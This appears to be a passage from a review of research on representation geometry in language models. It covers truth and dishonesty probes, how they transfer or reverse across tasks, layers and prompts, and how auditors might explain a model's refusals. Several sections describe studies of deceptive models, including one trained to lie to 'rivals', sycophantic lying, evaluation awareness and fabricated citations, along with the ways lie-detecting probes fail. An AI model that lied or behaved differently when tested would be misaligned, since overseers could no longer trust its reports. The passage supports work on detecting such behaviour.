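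The effects were weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the one the researchers found. The researchers suggest that small models rely on more diffuse representations, but the comparison with random subspaces is also much less informative in this model, because the subspace they found fills 1,537 of its 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures, on average, about 75% of a vector's squared length. The corresponding figure for the 70-billion-parameter model is 14%.

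### Subspaces that a method makes perpendicular

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for subspaces without choosing a concept in advance. Its method rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces, so that within each subspace every activation lies close to some other activation. The evidence about the model comes from patching rather than from the right angles, which the method imposes.

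They used prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When a model then completes a second sentence about his prize, it can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Qwen2.5-1.5B copied about 60% of the time. The researchers wrote a second prompt that replaced Planck with an invented person, so that the model had nothing to recall. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from that run made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted copying did not change the rate of recalled answers. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. This is evidence that the two subspaces control output separately, which the timer planes did not do even though they could be read separately.

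### How context moves individual concepts

Building displacements from averages assumes that a change of context moves different concepts in much the same way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this assumption on about 1,000 words in 23 models. They placed each word in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to its category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge about it. They calculated the word's displacement for each of the five by subtracting its activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in that prompt.

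They conclude that no single direction dominates, because the leading principal component accounts for only 7% to 15% of the variance in displacements. But variance leaves out any movement that all the words share. Their other measure, the average squared angle between a word's displacement and the mean direction, was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart. The words therefore share a direction of movement, but each word's displacement also has a large component of its own, which is an interaction between word and context.

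The individual components are partly systematic. Concrete words moved in directions closer to the mean than abstract words, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.41 between concreteness and closeness. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues used similarities between displacements in one model to predict the displacements of new words in another, and these predictions were better than those made with shuffled similarities.

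They did not test whether any of this movement affects output. If it does, adding one average vector to every word would reproduce only the part of a context's effect that all words share. Patching from a run with the same word in the new context would also reproduce the part specific to each word, so comparing the two edits would show how much that part matters.

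## Whether truth directions carry over from one setting to another

Researchers measure a concept direction on a limited set of texts, and it is useful for other texts only if the model represents the concept the same way in them. They have tested this most thoroughly for truth, partly because a reliable truth probe could help auditors notice when a model states something it represents as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction that carries over between topics. For example, probes they trained on number comparisons separated correct from incorrect Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy.

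Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked whether wording alone could explain such transfer. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without any language model, and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's published probes for two Llama-2 models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
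| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| City locations, plain | City locations, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. In the first two rows the wording was no help, so the probes must have relied on something the model had learned or computed. The probes in the last two rows were trained on only one form of statement. The wording classifier was 99% accurate on new "larger than" statements, perhaps because it had learned that those beginning with a high number are usually true. That rule gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" statements, and the 13B model's probe did almost as badly on them as the classifier. The probes that transferred well were trained on statements together with their opposites.

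### Directions that differ between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied a related property, whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each set, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the answer.

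Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or arithmetic questions. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for two general-knowledge sets whose probes transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. Azizian and colleagues call directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but that threshold is loose, since unrelated directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

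More varied training did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. The best weighted combination of the other six probes also did much worse, and a more complex nonlinear classifier was no better.

Other results on transfer are mixed. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal truth directions for different tasks. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a general truthfulness probe had an AUC of 0.434 for distinguishing fabricated citations from real ones, slightly worse than chance. But in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained only on falsehoods about the context also detected falsehoods about the model itself, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

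### General and specific directions side by side

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that one model can have both general and domain-specific truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

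These probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt asked for a dishonest persona, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as the lie.

Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying and three earlier tests of honesty. The resulting direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. They removed this direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. After they removed the directions that several domains shared, each domain still had directions that worked well there but performed close to chance elsewhere.

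The two papers' results can both be true because the papers test different things. Azizian and colleagues find a direction on some tasks and test it on another. Ying and colleagues include every domain in the training data, so their scores of 0.85 to 1.00 show that a suitable direction exists, but not that training on fewer domains would find it. Training a probe on one domain does not favor a general direction over one that works only in that domain. When Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on all seven of their sets, it did only slightly worse than the specialized probes, which is consistent with Ying and colleagues' result.

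A direction can work in every domain even if the domains don't share a code for truth. Suppose truth changes activations only along the first axis in biology and only along the second in arithmetic. Each domain's probe would be at chance in the other, but the sum of the two probes, (1, 1), would work in both. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a similar sum.

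The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared code, because each probe was trained on only one kind. However, the same language model wrote the short statements in four of the five sets, so they may share other features. The two papers also label different properties. A model's answer can be wrong because the model does not know the answer, so a probe for correct answers may detect uncertainty, which the model may represent differently in biology and in arithmetic.

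### A cosine that predicts transfer

Plain cosines can also make probes look more different than they are in practice. Ying and colleagues used a weighted version that ignores directions along which the test data hardly vary. For two probes a and b, and a covariance matrix Σ of the test activations,

weighted cosine = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb)).

The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is 0.83, because the second axis barely affects either probe's score. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

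The close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that domain and labels it almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as being accurate. The calculation also needs labelled data from the test domain, so it can help explain why transfer failed but can't be used to predict a failure in a domain without labels.

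### Reversed on negated statements

Whether a truth direction carries over depends on the layer as well as the domain. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms.

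A probe that had found nothing relevant would have an AUC of about 0.5, whereas one that scores 0 ranks the statements perfectly but in the wrong order. The early probes must therefore have found a property that goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Whether the city and country match is one such property:

| Statement | True? | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|
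| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

In terms of the earlier example with coloured shapes, truth corresponds to shape, negation corresponds to colour, and the match is the interaction component. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, a general truth direction explained about 10% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38%. If we treat these shares as the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors, the parallelism score (PS) is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or roughly −0.6. At layer 12 each direction explained about 33%, which gives a PS near 0, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other. They conclude that the two-dimensional truth code earlier researchers had found at layer 12 is a passing stage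 in the model's processing.

The layer at which truth becomes readable also depends on the task. Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and for counting tasks, such as judging the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" when it is followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model can solve the two-city version by checking each city separately, so the shorter task may not involve counting.

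Changing the text's format can also affect whether a truth direction carries over. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a truth probe to text in a chat format. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. Its typical scores also shifted between formats, so a fixed threshold could fail even where the direction carried over.

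### Truth and the expected answer

A reversed score is especially easy to misread in a model that lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had an "ally" or a "rival" ask for it. Jayabahu then used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer across three training runs.

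On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. They are always opposite on rival trials, where a probe for the expected answer would score close to 0 as a truth probe. An auditor could mistake such a score for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. When Jayabahu trained a new linear probe on ally and rival trials together, it could still read the truth from the same rival activations, with an AUC of 1.000.

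The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled examples of lying, which an auditor may not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. In another version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only deeper in the network. This makes copying less likely there, although Gemma lied on only some of the rival trials.

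Ying and colleagues' results on inverted data, where the prompt asks for falsehoods, fit the same explanation. A probe trained only on these data had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

### How much depends on the prompt

Even a neutral instruction can change a truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one from the statements alone. Differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions, so the change came mainly from asking for a judgement.

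Background information also changes the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in four models. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and moved closer together in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. However, the models had instructions to support or refute each statement, and both vectors include the difference between these instructions, so some of the similarity in the middle layers may have nothing to do with truth.

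In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for dishonesty in Gemma-2-9B. They trained each probe to distinguish the model's activations on factual statements after an honest instruction from its activations on the same statements after a dishonest one. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

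The choice of layer explained only 2.7% in Gemma. Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so this is consistent with the reversals in early layers. On a test in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the usual pair of instructions gave an AUC of 0.374. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697, though the researchers identified it as the best pair only after seeing the results.

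*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolated the effect of wording more strictly. Noël studied evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use, but the directions are differences between average activations, like many truth directions. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then used every combination to make 36 pairs, with the same task text in both halves of each pair.

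In ten open models, directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Among four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, only 0.8% of the variance in the probes' scores came from consistent differences between the models. Larger models scored higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have reported either trend. Noël did not measure truth directions, and the 0.8% figure is based on only four models, but the near-perfect agreement within a pair shows that a direction can look very stable when researchers have not varied its prompt.

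### Detecting truth and changing it

The best direction for detecting truth also differs from the best one for steering (displacing activations to change the output). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a range of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and Σ is the covariance within each class, the directions are

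w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference itself. A smaller λ gives a probe that favours axes along which answers of the same class vary little. To compare steering fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on predictions for unrelated text.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two steered better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

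Trained probes can be nearly perpendicular even when the concept directions are identical. Suppose truth changes the average activation by (2, 1) in two different tasks, so PS is 1. In the first task, activations within each class have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and in the second task these variances are swapped. The best probes are then (0.5, 10) and (20, 0.25), with a cosine of 0.06. If activations within each class are normally distributed, the first probe would have an AUC of 0.99 on its own task and 0.65 on the other, while the mean difference would have an AUC of 0.81 on the first task and 0.95 on the second. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between trained probes therefore don't show that the concept directions were equally far apart.

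The example also suggests why steering along a probe's direction can work poorly. The first probe's direction is 61 degrees from the mean difference, so only about half of a push along it goes in the direction in which true and false examples differ on average. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along most domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while steering along their general direction slightly reduced it. All of these directions came from probes, so the general direction's failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a general truth code.

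Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect.

### Choosing conditions, layers and prompts

A cross-condition test should vary truth, negation and the expected answer independently, to separate truth from properties that can be mistaken for it. This gives eight conditions, as in the monkey experiment. Researchers also need to report each held-out condition separately, because a probe with an AUC of 1 on plain statements and 0 on negated ones averages 0.5, the same as a probe that performs at chance.

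A probe's accuracy on its training conditions is a poor guide to which layer to use. Layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice for simple facts by that standard, but its probe is reversed on negated facts. It is safer to choose the layer by how well probes transfer to some new conditions, and to keep other conditions for the final test.

Some prompt wordings also need to be held out. Noël calculates that adding test items would barely improve the reliability of comparisons between models, and that about nine or ten pairs of prompts would be enough only under favourable assumptions.

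Retraining the probe for every prompt can create differences that the prompts did not cause. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about how to answer rivals. Probes retrained on ally trials under each instruction had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, but a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on ally trials. So most of the apparent effect of the instructions came from the retraining. Fixed probes can mislead too. In Gemma-2-9B, probes trained on prompts that stated the bit had AUCs as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, while probes retrained on the inference task reached 1.000.

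## Whether geometry measured on familiar data predicts failure on new data

Testing whether a probe works in a new setting requires labelled examples from that setting, which an auditor may not have. Geometry would be more useful if measuring it on familiar data could predict which models will fail on new data. Researchers test this by measuring the geometry of many networks on familiar data and checking whether it correlates with performance on new data. Most of this work is on image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

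### The shape of a class

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied the last layer before an image classifier's output. A network's activations for many photographs of cats form a cloud of points, which is the class manifold for cats. The researchers measured how easily a flat boundary can separate such clouds. They projected the clouds onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions, N, at which the classes stay separable at least half the time. For P classes,

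N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which images of the same class vary, counted with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. R is the effective radius, the size of that variation relative to the cloud's centre. Ψ is the effective utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has reduced variation within classes without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate. Shrinking every cloud to a single point brings Ψ close to 0.

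### Predicting transfer to new categories

The researchers trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained 48 networks for each combination of network type and optimizer (the rule for updating weights), using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. The networks were 88% to 95% accurate on new photographs from the same ten categories. To measure transfer, the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories.

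Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new categories. This correlation was strong across network types, sizes and optimizers, whereas accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor. The comparison only makes sense among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks have high-dimensional clouds but transfer poorly.

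Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues then tried the method on 20 published architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train them. They predicted that whichever set had both the higher dimension and the higher utility on ImageNet would transfer better to nine other collections, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error, which left 14 architectures and 126 comparisons.

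In one of these architectures, RegNet_Y 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78% to 81% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6. Accuracy on car models fell from 54% to 41%, as the method predicted. Over all 126 comparisons, 92 predictions were right. The paper compares this 73% with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but the 37% covers all 20 architectures. The published scores allow a comparison on the same 14:

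| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Always the higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%) |

Geometry favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Choosing by geometry was right in only seven more of the 126 comparisons than always choosing the older weights, and that whole gain came from the other architecture, Wide ResNet. Geometry did identify the older weights as better in advance, when ImageNet accuracy favoured the newer ones. But many of the newer weights may share training changes that hurt transfer, so the comparisons are far from independent.

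The method was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers, the architecture closest to language models. Other geometric measures and combinations, including simpler counts of dimensions, did about as well as this pair of measures and were right 62% to 76% of the time.

### Whether compression indicates a shortcut

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that networks with heavily compressed classes rely on a few overspecialized features, as in shortcut learning. In a well-known example, a network recognizes cows in pastures but not on beaches because it relies on the grass. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a similar classifier that recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them.

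This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because nobody planted a shortcut or checked which features the networks used. A network can also compress its classes for a harmless reason. Suppose one network recognizes cows by their shape and discards everything else. It would recognize a cow on a beach, but its activations would be little help in telling flowers apart. Another network might recognize cows by the grass while keeping information about petals and car doors. It would transfer better to new categories but fail to recognize the cow on the beach.

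This kind of failure involves new images with the old labels, such as a cow on a beach. The closest test in the paper used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy on the original images was the best predictor in that test, though not a fully reliable one, and the link with compression did not hold. Corrupting an image differs from removing a shortcut, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it provides no support where an auditor would most need it.

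### Simpler geometry and better robustness

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report a result that at first looks like the opposite. They took checkpoints of image networks during training on CIFAR-10 and built a graph for each class, linking two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours. Their main measure, spectral complexity, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. It tends to be higher when there are more alternative routes between images. For four images with equally strong links, the product is 1.5 if the links form a chain and about 2.4 if every image is linked to every other.

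Checkpoints with lower spectral complexity were more accurate on newly collected or corrupted images of the same ten categories, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation disappeared or reversed when Hazratian and Zia shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs, so it depends on how the network arranges each class. But simpler statistics correlated with accuracy at least as strongly, at −0.91 for the average length of the activations and 0.93 for how unevenly they spread across directions.

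High correlations are also easy to get when the checkpoints come from the same run. Accuracy on all kinds of images tends to rise during training, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. The checkpoint with the lowest complexity was the most accurate on shifted images, but it came from epoch 199, apparently the end of the run, so choosing the last checkpoint would have worked as well.

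There is also an inconsistency in a second test, which used corrupted images from another collection, Tiny-ImageNet. The paper describes using the same checkpoints and again measuring geometry only on CIFAR-10, so the same checkpoint as before should have had the lowest complexity. Instead, the epoch 20 checkpoint had the lowest, so some detail of the setup must differ from the description.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Spectral complexity doesn't count dimensions. With equal links, the four images in the chain would give the same value whether they lay on a straight line or along a curve that bends through three dimensions. Hazratian and Zia also compared stages of training on old categories, while Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared finished networks on new ones.

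### Different geometries of rich learning

An earlier study found both patterns in the same networks. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the richness of learning, meaning how much training changed the networks' internal features. As learning became richer, accuracy rose on both the original images and corrupted versions of them. Transfer to the new categories in CIFAR-100 also improved at first but fell sharply in the richest networks. More specialized features can therefore improve accuracy on familiar categories, even when images are corrupted, while making transfer to new categories worse.

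This also helps explain the view that low-dimensional codes generalize. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with more compact final layers were more accurate on new images from the familiar categories. A network that represents only whether a digit is odd and whether it is above 4 could apply both concepts to any handwriting, but it would fail at any task that needs other information, such as telling a 5 from a 7.

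Effective dimension describes variation within classes, so it also differs from the parallelism score (PS), which compares the directions between them. A network could encode shape along parallel directions and still preserve the colour, size and position of every square, which would give it both a high PS and a high effective dimension.

Chou, Le and colleagues show that rich learning can take different geometric forms. In the formula for N, if the utility is 1, two classes need ten dimensions whether D = 10 and R = 1 or D = 6.25 and R = 2, although the clouds in the second case are wider and vary in fewer directions. Such differences appeared in small two-layer networks, where moderately rich learning reduced both radius and dimension, while very rich learning reduced dimension further but increased the radius.

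The same team trained recurrent networks on decision tasks from neuroscience and varied the structure of the initial weights. The networks ended up with about equally separable classes, but those whose initial weights had a low rank (fewer independent patterns of connection) changed more during training and finished with a larger radius and a smaller dimension.

Even the collapse in transfer differed between architectures. The CIFAR-100 clouds became harder to separate in VGG-11 mainly because their radius grew, and in ResNet-18 because their dimension grew. So we can't infer the resulting geometry from knowing that learning was rich, let alone which property the network learned. A network that learned to detect weapon words could have changed its features as much as one that learned to detect harm.

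### Predictions for language models

The most relevant large comparison of language models gives little support for using geometry to predict failure on new data. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models that varied in size, amount of training text and training settings. They tested whether effective rank, the measure of overall spread, predicted a model's loss on a separate collection of computer code. For final-layer activations, the correlation with loss was 0.83, but it fell to 0.12 after they controlled for the training settings. A model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on the code better than effective rank did.

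The image results may have the same problem, because Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay, either of which could affect both geometry and transfer. Such a correlation could still help an auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained, as long as it holds for models trained in other ways. Effective rank also doesn't measure the geometry of individual concepts, which might predict failure better.

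Concept geometry has predicted which questions a given model will get wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. It included only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, and measured the angle between the model's activations for the two steps. Llama-3.2-3B was more likely to fail on the combined question when the two activations pointed in similar directions. When questions were grouped by this similarity, the correlation between similarity and accuracy across the groups was −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so single questions are harder to predict. The method finds difficult inputs for one model, but it doesn't identify which of several models relies on a shortcut.

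Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, came closer to that question, using attention instead of geometry. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

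All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on new ones. Models with attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings too. Disabling the heads showed that some of these heads worked against that rule, so a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without producing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives examples of parentheses models whose attention patterns look meaningful but are misleading.

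Some of the one-layer models followed a third rule on new strings, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have been only about 75% accurate there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, measuring what a model uses on familiar data could miss the rule it follows on new data.

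### Planted shortcuts

A more direct test would be to plant a known shortcut in the training data of many language models, measure their geometry on familiar examples, and check which models still follow the shortcut once it stops working. No published study seems to have done this, though several have done parts of it.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the training data contained a signal that always agreed with the right answer, such as whether the answer fell at an odd or even position in the text. After the researchers broke this link, models that wrote out their reasoning in one continuous text usually followed the signal. Models that could not see the signal while answering stayed accurate. The researchers recorded the models' answers but did not measure their geometry. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading correlations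 to test whether hallucination detectors, including probes of a model's activations, still worked. It did not try to predict which models would rely on the correlations.

*Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (2021) cites a finding that a feature's influence on a model's decisions depends on how easily a probe can extract it and how often it occurs with the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) likewise reports that reliance on a shortcut depends on how available the feature is to the network and how well it predicts the answer. Comparing how strongly a model represents the shortcut and the intended concept might therefore predict failure on new data better than the overall shape of its classes does.

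The planted shortcut would also have to fail occasionally in the familiar data. If every harmful request mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, only two of the four combinations of harm and weapon words exist. PS needs a second direction to compare and CCGP needs a condition to hold out, so neither can be calculated. The class manifolds can still be measured, but they are the same whether the examples are divided by harm or by weapon words.

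## What an auditor could conclude from concept geometry

An auditor who wants to know why a model refuses dangerous requests needs examples in which harm and its usual signs come apart. Suppose the auditor collects some and finds that harm has a fairly consistent direction in the model's activations. Concluding that the model learned to recognize harm, and refuses because of it, still takes four more claims:

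- The direction follows harm itself and not something that usually accompanies harm.
- The pattern is stronger than anything the same method finds in null controls.
- The pattern also appears in kinds of request that the auditor did not use to find it.
- The model's refusals depend on it.

Each of these claims has failed in at least one study. One truth probe had learned to detect which answer the task called for rather than which answer was true. Nonsense categories produced the same right angles as real ones, and probes for true statements gave reversed results on negated statements. Changing a timer that could be read from the models' internal states barely changed their output.

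### Harmful requests and alarming wording

People can ask for harmful things calmly and for harmless things in alarming words, so crossing the two properties gives four kinds of request. Suppose that harm, wording and their interaction have perpendicular components of length 0.3, 1 and 0.2 in the activations. Leaving out the overall mean, the averages are:

| Request | Harm axis | Wording axis | Interaction axis |
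|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb (harmful, alarming) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Read a neighbour's email (harmful, calm) | 0.3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Kill a frozen program (harmless, alarming) | −0.3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Bake bread (harmless, calm) | −0.3 | −1 | 0.2 |

Yang and colleagues' formula gives a parallelism score (PS) of (0.09 − 0.04)/(0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.38, for harm and (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.92, for wording. The model represents both properties, but it represents wording much more strongly and consistently.

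In ordinary data, most harmful requests sound alarming and most harmless ones don't, so the auditor might train a probe only on requests like the bomb and the bread. The average harmful request minus the average harmless one is then (0.6, 2, 0). The probe therefore multiplies the harm coordinate by 0.3, adds the wording coordinate, and labels a request harmful if the total is above 0. The bomb scores 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and the bread scores −1.09, so the probe labels both correctly. But it mislabels the email request, which scores 0.09 − 1 = −0.91, as harmless, and the frozen program request, which scores 0.91, as harmful. A probe trained this way mislabels the crossed requests whenever the squared length of the harm component (here 0.3² = 0.09) is less than that of the wording component (1² = 1).

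A test set with no crossed requests would not reveal the reversal, because the probe classifies every bomb and loaf request in it correctly. If 5% of the test requests were crossed, accuracy would still be 95%, which many auditors would accept. The reversal is obvious only when the auditor scores the crossed requests separately and gets 0%.

That 0% shows that the probe learned wording, but it doesn't show that the model did. The same method would find the harm axis if the probe were trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of request, because the effects of wording and its interaction with harm would cancel out.

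An average can hide the problem in cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), as it can for truth probes that reverse on negated statements. Suppose activations vary around each kind's average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. There are four ways to hold out one harmful and one harmless kind of request. A probe trained on the two alarming kinds is about 92% accurate on the two calm ones, and vice versa. A probe trained on the bomb and bread requests is about 0% accurate on the other two kinds, and vice versa. The average of the four accuracies is 46%, close to chance.

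Two models could have exactly these activations, yet one could refuse when the harm coordinate is positive and the other when the wording coordinate is positive. Every measure of their geometry at this layer would be identical, because the models differ only in how later layers use the activations. To tell them apart, the auditor could change the email request's harm coordinate from 0.3 to −0.3. This would make the first model comply but not affect the second, which was already complying. Replacing the bomb request's activation with the bread request's would not help, because it would change both coordinates and make both models comply. Interventions therefore need crossed requests, just as probes do.

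### How much a result should change an auditor's mind

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have learned harm or wording, and that a certain pattern appears in 90% of models that learned harm and 60% of models that learned wording. Among 100 models of each kind, 150 would show the pattern, and 90 of those would have learned harm. Seeing the pattern should therefore raise the auditor's confidence that the model learned harm only from 50% to 60%. If the pattern appeared in just 10% of models that learned wording, 100 of the 200 models would show it, and 90 of those would have learned harm, so the auditor's confidence should rise to 90%.

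In general,

odds after = odds before × (share of concept models with the pattern ÷ share of shortcut models with it).

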